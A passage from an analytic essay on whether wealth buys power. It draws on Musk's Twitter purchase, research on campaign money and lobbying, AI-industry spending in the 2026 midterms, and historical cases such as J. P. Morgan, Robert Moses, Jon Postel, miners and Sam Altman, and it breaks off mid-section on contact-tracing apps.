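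Whether a controlling position can be bought depends heavily on its legal form. Someone with enough money can usually buy a company whose ordinary shares carry all the votes. A nonprofit's board can refuse to sell control, and so can the holders of special shares like the ones that decide most votes at Anthropic. Money alone can't buy some important positions, mostly because somebody designed them that way, and the same people or their successors may later change the design.

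### What the buyer of Twitter got

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and could use his control rights at once. Within about a week he had dismissed the chief executive and roughly half the staff. He loosened the rules on what people could post, restored accounts the previous management had banned, including Donald Trump's, and later renamed the service X.

Musk could not make the advertisers stay. General Motors and Volkswagen were among those that soon paused their spending, and he said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their advertising that November, after he endorsed an antisemitic post. In the terms of the worked example, these companies had a low d, because Twitter carried only a small part of the world's online advertising and a carmaker that left could buy space from Google or Meta the same day.

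Some publishers also found that they depended on Twitter less than they might have feared. The American broadcaster NPR stopped posting there in April 2023, after Twitter labelled it "state-affiliated media". Six months later, Nieman Reports found that NPR's web traffic had fallen by only about a percentage point.

Most ordinary users could not leave as easily. A social network is worth little to someone whose friends and readers are not on it, so the value of switching to a rival depends on who else switches. A million people might all prefer a rival service and still stay where they are, because nobody wants to move first. Bluesky, a similar service, passed 20 million users in November 2024, when many people left X after the American presidential election, but X still had hundreds of millions.

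The purchase was a poor investment for years. By the autumn of 2024 the fund manager Fidelity had marked down its stake in the company by nearly 80 per cent. In March 2025 Musk's AI company xAI bought X in a deal that valued X's shares at $33 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what anyone else would have paid.

The political return looks much better. Musk's account became the most followed on the service, and he used it to endorse Trump in July 2024 and interview him live that August. After the election, Trump put him in charge of a drive to cut federal spending. It is hard to say how much of this the $44 billion bought, because Musk also spent more than $250 million on the election and ran a rocket company that the government relied on. Experiments on X's feed test more directly whether control of the ranking can change users' political views.

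Musk's new influence seems to have helped him with advertisers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that a lawyer for X had pressed the advertising group Interpublic to get its clients to spend more on the site. Interpublic executives took this as a hint that the government might hold up their planned merger. The advertisers' alternatives to X were as good as before, but refusing might now delay Interpublic's merger, which had nothing to do with where its clients advertised.

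For some years, buying Twitter left Musk with less wealth and probably more power, which supports the distinction between the two. But he used his wealth to get that power, so the case doesn't fit a simple rule.

People left over the many changes Musk made rather than over the purchase itself. Someone who bought a payment network and changed nothing would probably lose hardly any shops. A buyer acquires whatever dependence already exists, then finds out how much of it survives his demands. Suppliers may leave too. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor. People with good alternatives do leave, but a buyer can expect to keep the rest for quite a long time.

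### Why campaign money has small returns

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines a puzzle posed by the economist Gordon Tullock. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 U.S. national elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations bought policy, they would be such a bargain that companies should give far more than they do.

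The 2003 paper "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" reviewed about forty studies of whether donations from interest groups change how members of Congress vote. In roughly three out of four instances, the donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. The influence of donations is hard to measure because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. A member who takes oil money and votes for oil companies might have voted that way anyway. The paper's own analysis compared members with themselves over time, as their donations rose and fell, and found no detectable effect on votes. It concluded that most donations are a form of political participation, like going to a rally, rather than an investment.

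Because votes on the floor of Congress are public, donors may have more influence earlier, when officials decide whom to listen to. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that these members were local donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they thought they were meeting donors. Because the assignment was random, prior agreement between donors and officials cannot explain the gap. The donations bought access, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

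Money spent on voters has to change their minds or get them to the polls. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on persuasion. Its best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they support by then. Campaigns had some effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. The experiments mostly tested mail, phone calls and visits, so the conclusion is less certain for television.

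Rivals can also cancel out whatever effect the money has. Tullock proposed a simple formula for contests of this kind, in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

p = x / (x + y)

Here x is what one side spends and y is what the other side spends. If winning is worth $40 million to each side, each does best by spending $10 million and has an even chance of winning. A side that becomes ten times richer has no reason to spend more, because its best choice depends on what winning is worth and what its rival spends, not on its own wealth. But if the rival can afford only $1 million, the richer side does best by spending about $5.3 million, which gives it an 84 per cent chance. In this model, wealth matters when the other side is too poor to match the richer side's spending.

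The formula probably exaggerates the effect of money on large elections. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries, far more than his rivals, and won only American Samoa before withdrawing. The money did have some effect, since he rose to about 16 per cent in national polls before most voters had seen him debate. An unknown candidate with the same views and no money would have had no chance of doing that.

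The Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2025 is a better example of opponents matching a donor's spending. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Donors on the other side gave money in response, total spending reached about $100 million, and Schimel lost by ten percentage points. Schimel's opponents also made Musk's involvement a theme of their campaign, so some of Musk's money may have hurt Schimel.

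### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, two political networks with money from the AI industry backed opposite policies. Leading the Future's donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter regulation, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table also includes Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, because the AI networks copied its methods. The Fairshake figures come from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and the rest come from NDTV Profit.

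| Network | What it wanted | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter AI regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal AI regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Fairshake | Rules that favour cryptocurrency | $154.5 million | 74 of 74 favourites won, and 10 of 18 in competitive races |

Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of the candidates it gave to were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. White calls the same habit at Fairshake a "back the winners" strategy, but about half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost. Sledge (2026) analysed official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI networks had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

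The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but he lost. Tullock's formula, applied to these two sums, gives Bores a 65 per cent chance of winning. A single loss doesn't disprove that estimate, and other groups and issues also affected the result.

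Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI networks' largest bet in the general election also failed. The candidate was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending on her at more than $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, instead attribute $4.8 million in spending to a closely linked group. They also report that Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

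These defeats do not prove that the money had no effect. Donors spend most when their candidates are in trouble, so Graham might have lost by more without the help. A national swing to the Democrats also hurt Republicans who had no support from technology companies. The field experiments are better evidence of the effect of spending, because they compare people who were randomly assigned to be contacted or not.

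Ohio offers a slightly better comparison because the same candidate ran twice. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. Public opinion may explain more of the difference than the money. Brown had campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger about data centres as one cause of Democratic victories. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

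Election results may also understate what the donors got, because a large fund can work as a threat. White attributes much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of it. Leading the Future announced that it had $140 million committed but, by its own minimum figure, spent well under half of that. Spending records would not show whether a member of Congress had quietly dropped an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was.

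But the threat also caused problems for the people making it. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Another donor, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Brockman could easily afford the donation, but it was harder for him to risk a quarrel with skilled staff whom his company needed and who could find work elsewhere.

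### Where money does seem to buy policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence on the other side. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then estimated how closely the outcomes followed the preferences of people with average incomes, people with incomes near the top tenth, and organised interest groups.

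The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. The views of average citizens made almost no difference after controlling for the other groups.

In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Other critics have argued that the statistical method understates the influence of average citizens, because it is hard to separate the influence of groups whose opinions are so similar.

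The reply weakens the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but the rich may still have a smaller advantage than that claim implies. Counting majorities treats a proposal that the rich narrowly prefer the same as one they care about intensely. Neither result can be applied directly to billionaires, because the affluent people in the data were roughly the top tenth of earners, most of whom have never funded a political campaign. They may get their way because they vote more, or because officials come from similar backgrounds.

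Studies of lobbying come closer to measuring what money does. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, examined a 2004 tax break for American companies that brought foreign profits home. Companies that had lobbied for it saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure comes from a successful campaign, so it is poor evidence of the average return on lobbying. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, also included failures. She found that lobbying only slightly changed the chance that Congress would adopt a policy, but the policies were worth so much that the average return was still over 130 per cent.

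So money can have a small effect on a decision and still be well worth spending. This also partly explains Tullock's puzzle. Lobbying can be very profitable for a company with billions at stake, even if doubling the budget would not double the result.

Part of what lobbyists sell is a connection to a politician, which clients lose when that politician leaves office. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent, although they knew as much about policy as before.

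Opponents can match lobbying too. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between how much money a side had and whether it won. Many issues had wealthy organisations on both sides, and most often policy did not change.

That last result helps anyone who wants the law to stay the same. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers can help block a bill even when it cannot get one passed. Leading the Future's spokesman similarly observed after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking a law is also a use of power, so the AI industry's money may have bought more than its election results suggest, at least for companies that prefer the present rules.

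### Money that builds the system

All three premises concern people who want influence over an existing position, system or public. A company can also spend money to build a new system and wait for people to depend on it.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That was 77 per cent more than in 2025, and more than 6,000 times what the two AI networks together reported spending on the elections. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the public argument about data centres hides the wider political and financial influence of the companies behind them.

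The most serious objection to separating wealth from the power of controlling a system is that few can try to gain that power without wealth. Few organisations can pay to develop a leading AI model. Users also have fewer alternatives, because every competitor has to raise similar sums.

However, a company with enough money to build a system may still be unable to make people depend on it. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for about $7 billion to support its own phone operating system. The system worked, but most people already had phones from Apple or ones that ran Google's Android, and developers saw little reason to write apps for a third system. The following year, Microsoft wrote off more than it had paid for the business.

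### The claim that survives

Money can buy power. Musk bought Twitter, donors get meetings that other constituents do not, and lobbying often pays. The evidence suggests that money reliably buys what a willing seller can hand over, such as advertising time, a majority of ordinary shares or a data centre. It much less reliably buys the decisions of people who have not agreed to sell them and can go elsewhere.

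On this view, money should be most effective when few voters are paying attention, when the aim is to block a change, or when an ordinary listed company controls a system whose users have poor alternatives. It should be least effective in a well-known contest where both sides have rich supporters, and against a controller whose position cannot be bought. Most of the cases here fit that pattern, but they are famous cases, so they would not include a donor who quietly got what he wanted from an obscure committee.

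Wealth is a poor measure of power under the narrower claim too. Two people with $44 billion each could have very different amounts of power, depending on which systems were for sale when they wanted to buy one and how easily users could leave those systems.

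## People who had influence without equity

If power comes from controlling a system that others need, some people should have had a lot of power while owning little or none of the system they controlled. A banker, a city official, an engineer, two groups of manual workers and a chief executive all seem to fit. These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they are poor evidence of how often people have power without ownership. They are more useful for checking whether private wealth, a legal office or a good reputation would explain the same influence.

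### J. P. Morgan and the supply of credit

In October 1907, depositors were withdrawing money from New York's banks, and the banks were calling in loans to raise cash. The United States had no central bank to lend to sound banks that ran short. On 24 October the head of the stock exchange told the banker J. P. Morgan that brokers could not get enough money to complete their trades and that the exchange would have to close early. Morgan forbade it and raised the money from the city's leading bankers. His biographer Jean Strouse told Ferris, in *Richer Than Uncle Sam*, that Morgan asked for $20 million in ten minutes, while American Heritage's *The Magnitude of J. P. Morgan* reports that he raised $25 million in 15 minutes.

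Most of this money came from other people. John D. Rockefeller, the richest man in the country, deposited about $10 million in a New York bank during the panic. Morgan had roughly a tenth of Rockefeller's fortune, but he got at least twice the amount of Rockefeller's deposit from other bankers in a few minutes. He also decided who would get help. That week he let the Knickerbocker Trust fail, then saved another trust company after his examiners judged it sound.

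Companies depended on Morgan in calmer times too, because railways and steelworks needed more capital than they could earn. According to De Long (1990), before the First World War any corporate securities issue worth more than $10 million passed through one of a handful of banking houses. By custom these houses did not compete for each other's clients, so a railway that Morgan turned down had few alternatives. *J.P. Morgan and His Money Trust* (1995) explains that this looked more dangerous than a monopoly in farm machinery or sugar because every company may need to raise capital, so whoever controls access to it could put pressure on any industry.

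In 1912 a House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo tried to measure this "money trust" by counting seats on company boards. The best-known figure, 341 directorships in 112 corporations, covers Morgan's firm and its allied banks, according to Chest of Books' *Ramifications Of Power*, though people sometimes quote it as if Morgan had held them all. An exhibit in the House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Money Trust Investigation* (1912) has separate figures for the firm and for a wider group of 18 financial institutions.

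| Group | Directorships | Corporations | Combined resources or capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. P. Morgan & Co. alone | 63 | 39 | $10.0 billion |
| Morgan's firm and allied banks | 341 | 112 | $22.2 billion |
| All 18 institutions | 746 | 134 | $25.3 billion |

These totals overstate what Morgan controlled. The rest of a board can outvote one director, and adding a bank's assets to those of the railways it lends to counts some money twice. But his firm also had stronger forms of control. In a voting trust, shareholders keep their dividends but hand their votes to trustees for some years, and Morgan's firm supplied two of the three trustees at the Guaranty Trust Company. Morgan had also bought a majority of the shares in Equitable Life, an insurer with about $500 million in assets. He paid about $3 million for shares whose dividends were limited to less than $4,000 a year, so he probably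 didn't buy them for the income alone.

Morgan told the subcommittee that no one could control money. Its lawyer, Samuel Untermyer, asked him whether lenders gave credit mainly on the strength of money or property. Morgan replied that character came first and that "Money cannot buy it", according to the House Committee on Banking and Currency transcript. He said he had once given a million-dollar cheque to a man he knew had nothing, and that he would not lend to a man he distrusted, whatever the security. Untermyer objected that banks lent large sums at the stock exchange every day against collateral, without knowing the borrower. Morgan answered that he always found out who the borrower was, and called in the loan if the man did not satisfy him.

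Morgan had an obvious interest in describing his business as a matter of trust. His answer was also a weaker defence than he seems to have thought, because it meant that a borrower with good security still needed his personal approval.

He died three months later. *Money and Trust*, a chapter of Strouse's biography, puts his estate at about $80 million, while WEHD's *John Pierpont Morgan* gives the final appraisal as $69.5 million. Appraisers probably undervalued his art. Even the higher figure was less than 1 per cent of the resources of the 39 corporations where his firm had directors. It was still a large fortune, worth perhaps $1.2 billion in the 1990s, so Morgan did have wealth, though his influence went far beyond it.

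Rockefeller is supposed to have said, on reading the size of Morgan's estate, "And to think he wasn't even a rich man." The Art Newspaper (1999) repeats this as fact, but Strouse writes only that he "reportedly" said it. Financial History (2021) places the remark at Morgan's funeral and words it differently, saying that Morgan "owned all of us". Other accounts credit the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie with nearly the same words. The remark is probably a legend, since its wording, occasion and speaker vary and none of these accounts identifies anyone who heard it. The size of the estate is documented, however, and supports the same point.

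Politicians had begun to limit Morgan's power before he died. Theodore Roosevelt's government sued to break up one of his railway companies in 1902 and won. In December 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve, which gave banks somewhere else to borrow during a panic. According to DocsTeach, the investigation also led Congress to ban interlocking directorships, in which the same people sit on several companies' boards. In terms of power-dependence theory, the Federal Reserve gave banks a better alternative to relying on a private banker, and no later private banker had Morgan's position in a panic.

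### Robert Moses and the bridge tolls

Robert Moses built most of New York's modern bridges, parkways and parks, and once held twelve public offices at the same time without having been elected to any of them. He ran for governor in 1934 and lost by a landslide. His power came largely from the public authority, a government-owned corporation that can borrow money and charge for its services. Robert Caro explains in *The Power Broker* (1974) how Moses turned public authorities into a nearly independent government.

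An ordinary public authority sold bonds, built a bridge and used the tolls to repay the bondholders. It then closed down, and the bridge became free to cross. In 1937 Robert Moses drafted a law that let his Triborough Bridge Authority issue new bonds before it had repaid the old ones and spend the money on new projects, so it never had to close. By the 1960s its tolls were bringing in tens of millions of dollars a year that neither the mayor nor the governor controlled.

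Moses also wrote the authority's powers into its bond covenants, its promises to bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so as long as any bonds were outstanding, a legislature that tried to take back those powers would have to face the bondholders in court. A mayor could have refused to reappoint Moses when his term ended, but the mayors also needed him in his other jobs.

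Those jobs reinforced each other. As parks commissioner, Moses controlled land that roads had to cross. As construction coordinator, he represented the city when it asked Washington for money, and as head of slum clearance he chose which neighbourhoods to demolish. His engineers had detailed plans ready when federal grants became available, and a mayor who wanted a project to open before the next election had no comparable staff to turn to. Moses often threatened to resign, and for decades his superiors gave in.

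The people in the way of Moses's roads had much less power over him, since they could vote against the mayor but not against him. In the 1950s he routed a mile of the Cross-Bronx Expressway through about 1,500 apartments in East Tremont. The tenants proposed a nearby route that would have spared nearly all the apartments, but he refused to consider it.

He owned none of this and took no salary for most of his posts, but he controlled how the authority spent its money. He directed insurance business, legal fees and construction contracts to people whose support he wanted. He was buying influence in the ordinary way, but with money he could not keep or leave to his children.

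Caro may give Moses too much credit. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), edited by the historians Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, points out that other American cities built similar expressways and cleared similar slums without anyone like him. Federal programmes paid for much of this work everywhere. On Dahl's measure, Moses's power was only the difference between what New York built and what it would have built without him. He probably made more difference to the choice of route in East Tremont than to whether the city got expressways at all.

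People Moses depended on could still stop him. In 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt's War Department refused permission for a bridge Moses wanted between Brooklyn and Manhattan, and the city got a tunnel instead. In 1962 Moses threatened to resign, as he often had, and Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted his resignation from his state posts. Rockefeller then wanted Triborough's tolls to support the subways, and in 1968 he merged Triborough into a new transport agency.

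The covenants should have prevented the merger. But the bank that represented the bondholders was Chase Manhattan, whose president was the governor's brother, David. The bank sued to protect the covenants, then settled for slightly more interest for the bondholders. Moses had expected a senior role in the new agency, but he became a consultant, and the agency rarely asked for his advice.

### Jon Postel and the internet's root servers

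When someone types in a web address, software looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system. In 1998, thirteen root servers at the top of that system held copies of a short file listing the computers responsible for .com, .org, .uk and every other ending. Almost everyone who used the internet depended on that file, though very few knew it existed. Whoever edited the master copy could add a new ending or, in principle, remove one, after which names with that ending would gradually stop working for most people.

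Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had managed the lists of internet names and numbers since the network's early years. He did this under research contracts with the American government. A private company, Network Solutions, kept the master file on its own server under a separate government agreement and charged people for registering names in .com. On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of eight other root servers and asked them to copy the file from his computer instead.

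All eight operators did as Postel asked, although they worked for universities, companies and research networks in several countries and he had no legal authority over most of them. The servers run by Network Solutions, NASA and the American military kept using the company's copy. For several days the root of the internet had two sources, but nobody noticed a difference because the files were identical.

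Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, heard about the change while at a conference in Davos. He telephoned Postel and the university and told Postel to reverse it. Postel said he had been running a test, and within about a week the operators were copying the company's file again. Some people believed him, while others thought he was showing the government that the engineers could run the system without it. The Commerce Department released the government's own plan for managing internet names two days after Postel's email.

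Postel could split the root with one message, but he could not make the split last. He and his university relied on government contracts, and the operators had followed him because they trusted his judgement, so they could have stopped at any time. He also never tried to change the root zone file, so nobody found out how many operators would have helped him take control of .com away from Network Solutions.

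Postel died that October, a few weeks after the founding of ICANN, the nonprofit that took over his work. The American government kept final authority over the root file until 2016. A defence contractor had bought Network Solutions for less than $5 million in 1995, and in 2000 Verisign agreed to buy it for about $21 billion in shares. The company collected fees, while Postel never charged anyone for the coordinating role that gave him his influence.

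### Miners and dockworkers

Coal miners had neither money nor high office, but by 1900 most industrial economies would have stopped within weeks without them. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that this dependence helped to create mass democracy. Factories, trains, ships and city gasworks used coal, which came from a few regions and passed through a few railways, canals and docks. A fairly small number of workers could therefore interrupt the supply. Miners also worked in small teams underground, far from their managers, which made organising easier.

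Mitchell notes that American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average industrial worker between 1881 and 1905. In Britain, nearly a million miners stopped work in March 1912 to demand a minimum wage. Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines that month, but it did not set the amounts the miners wanted. In Mitchell's account, the threat of such strikes helped workers across Europe and North America win the vote, legal trade unions and social insurance.

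He contrasts coal with oil. Oil needs fewer workers, and they work mostly above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace many of the railwaymen who moved coal, and a tanker can change course if dockworkers strike at one port. He argues that American officials encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners.

This theory does not fit every country's history. New Zealand, largely a farming country, gave women the vote in 1893, while Germany had huge coalfields but no government answerable to parliament until the end of the First World War. The war also gave governments a strong reason to let more people vote, because they needed soldiers and munitions workers as well as coal. Oil workers have also used their position, as in 1978, when strikes in Iran's oilfields helped bring down the shah. Mitchell's explanation of why miners had bargaining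 power is more convincing than the claim that this power accounts for democracy.

British miners' power depended on how easily power stations could do without their coal. In early 1972 they picketed power stations as well as mines, and the government conceded a large pay rise after widespread power cuts. Another dispute led to a three-day working week in 1974. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed Britain and lost. Before the 1984 strike, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal at power stations and arranged to burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working during the strike. It lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners went back without an agreement.

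Dockworkers work at a similar chokepoint, because nearly all goods that travel by sea pass through a port. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. The bank JPMorgan estimated the strike could cost the American economy up to $4.5 billion a day, some of which businesses would recover later. That is at most $100,000 a day for each striker, many of whom earned $39 an hour or less.

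The strike lasted three days. The employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 per cent over six years, compared with their previous offer of nearly 50 per cent, and the two sides settled their dispute over automation in January 2025. The contract bars fully automated port equipment and lets employers bring in other new machinery only with guarantees for jobs. Automation is a more serious threat to dockworkers than any single employer, because it would give all employers an alternative to them. (The same worry applies to AI and many other kinds of work.)

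These workers also needed the government's tolerance. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days and chose not to, a month before an election. Air traffic controllers were also at a chokepoint, but when they struck illegally in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work. The service was much worse than before, but good enough for the government to defeat the strike.

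### Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the company it later set up to raise money. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they had a clear legal right to do, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman had no shares he could use to outvote them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

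More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. The directors formally controlled the company, but they would have controlled very little without its researchers, who could start work at Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Maurice Saatchi's departure from his advertising agency had worked similarly, except that OpenAI's staff got what they wanted without leaving.

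Other people's money helped Altman even though he had no equity. Many employees held stakes in OpenAI and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI's collapse would have ruined that deal. Microsoft's offer was credible because Microsoft was rich. Some employees may have signed mainly because everyone around them was signing. The letter is therefore good evidence that the board depended on the staff, but weaker evidence of how many employees were personally loyal to Altman.

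A restructuring in October 2025 turned the operating company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the company (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation appoints the company's directors, who can still dismiss Altman. He received no equity in the restructuring.

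Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked a court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. In 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises about the nonprofit.

The trial hurt Altman's reputation, but he kept his job. The Standard reports that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that by the autumn of 2023 she did not always think he was honest. Other witnesses defended him, including OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor.

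The trial evidence also showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reports that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company that holds much of his own wealth. He was trying to use his position at OpenAI to protect that wealth, whereas a wealth explanation would predict that his influence came from his money. Mint also reports that some shareholders privately suggested Taylor as a possible successor, though the largest investors said they supported Altman.

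By the autumn of 2026 Altman was saying that he should have taken equity. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair he had no direct stake, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He said that having no equity had turned out to destroy trust, because most people do not think about the world that way. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", then called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world.

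NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Altman later repeated the regret on stage beside OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year. Altman is the chief executive, but he has almost no equity in the company and his salary is around $76,000.

### Giving away wealth and keeping control

The founders of Anthropic may soon provide a contrasting case, of people who start with wealth and give most of it away. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of its co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. He mentions the pledge while discussing how to deal with the economic disruption that AI may cause.

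If the founders gave away four-fifths of their Class A shares after the public offering, they would be much less wealthy but have nearly as much control. Each founder's part of the total vote would fall from about 1.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent. They would still hold the Class F share, which outvotes all the other shares on most matters.

Amodei offered the pledge as a response to inequality of wealth, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to share out control. The donations could even add to the founders' influence if the founders choose which causes get the money. Their remaining fortunes would be a very poor measure of their power.

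### Wealth, office or reputation

Personal wealth is the weakest of the rival explanations. Miners, dockworkers and Postel had very little of it, and Moses was not rich compared with the bankers he dealt with. Morgan and Altman were rich, but in each case a much richer man had less influence over the same system. Morgan had more influence than Rockefeller over the banks in 1907 because he could direct other people's money as well as his own. Musk could not buy OpenAI's nonprofit or persuade a court to remove Altman as chief executive.

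Holding a legal office explains more, especially for Moses. His control rights came from laws and contracts, and he would have had little power as a private citizen with the same ideas. But Altman kept most of his influence after losing his office, and the directors still held theirs when they lost the dispute. Postel's contracts did not give him the right to redirect other people's servers. An office seems to give this kind of power when the law puts its holder in charge of something that others need and they will not bypass the holder.

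Reputation is harder to separate from control, because Morgan and Postel gained control through it. Bankers obeyed Morgan, and server operators obeyed Postel, out of trust. Many people also trust a good doctor or a respected professor, but governments don't step in to stop that doctor or professor. Postel's reputation mattered to the US government because the people who trusted him ran the root servers.

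In some of these cases, one thing changed while others stayed much the same, which allows a rough test.

| Case | What stayed much the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British miners, 1972 and 1984–85 | Their union and their lack of wealth | The government had stocks of coal and other fuel | They won the first strike and lost the second |
| Moses, 1968 | His fame and his modest wealth | He no longer ran Triborough | He could no longer decide what New York built |
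| Altman, 2023 | His wealth and his staff's support | He lost his office | He got it back within five days |
| Altman, 2026 | His wealth and his office | Witnesses damaged his reputation | He kept his job |

Other factors could help explain each of these outcomes. British miners in 1984 also faced new laws against secondary picketing and were divided among themselves, and Moses was 79 when he lost Triborough. Altman's reputation with outsiders may matter less than his reputation with his staff, which the trial might not have changed. Still, the outcomes fit a theory based on dependence better than one based on wealth, office or reputation alone.

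People who control a system without owning it are often easier to remove than an owner would be. Postel backed down after a phone call, and four directors could dismiss Altman in an afternoon, though the dismissal didn't last. Moses had the most protection, because the bond covenants protected his control much as the Class F share protects the control of Anthropic's founders. But the covenants belonged to the bondholders, who wanted interest payments and didn't particularly need Moses. Anthropic's founders hold their share through their own company, so nobody else can settle a dispute over it for them.

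## Network and platform owners against governments

A company can sometimes refuse a government's request, even though governments can fine people, imprison them and take their property. When France and the UK wanted Apple to relax a technical restriction during the pandemic in 2020, Apple refused. Later that year, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before it was due, and one of China's richest men could do nothing about it.

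Under power-dependence theory, these outcomes would depend on how badly each government needed what the company provided. This explanation is incomplete because a government may need a system without needing the people who currently control it. If officials can replace the controller and keep the system running, the controller has little protection, however many people use the system.

### Contact-tracing apps

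Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record which phones had been near each other, so that people who tested positive could warn those they had met. France and the UK wanted to hold these records in a central database that health officials could study. But iPhones normally stopped an app from using Bluetooth fully unless it was open on the screen, and few people would keep the app open all day.

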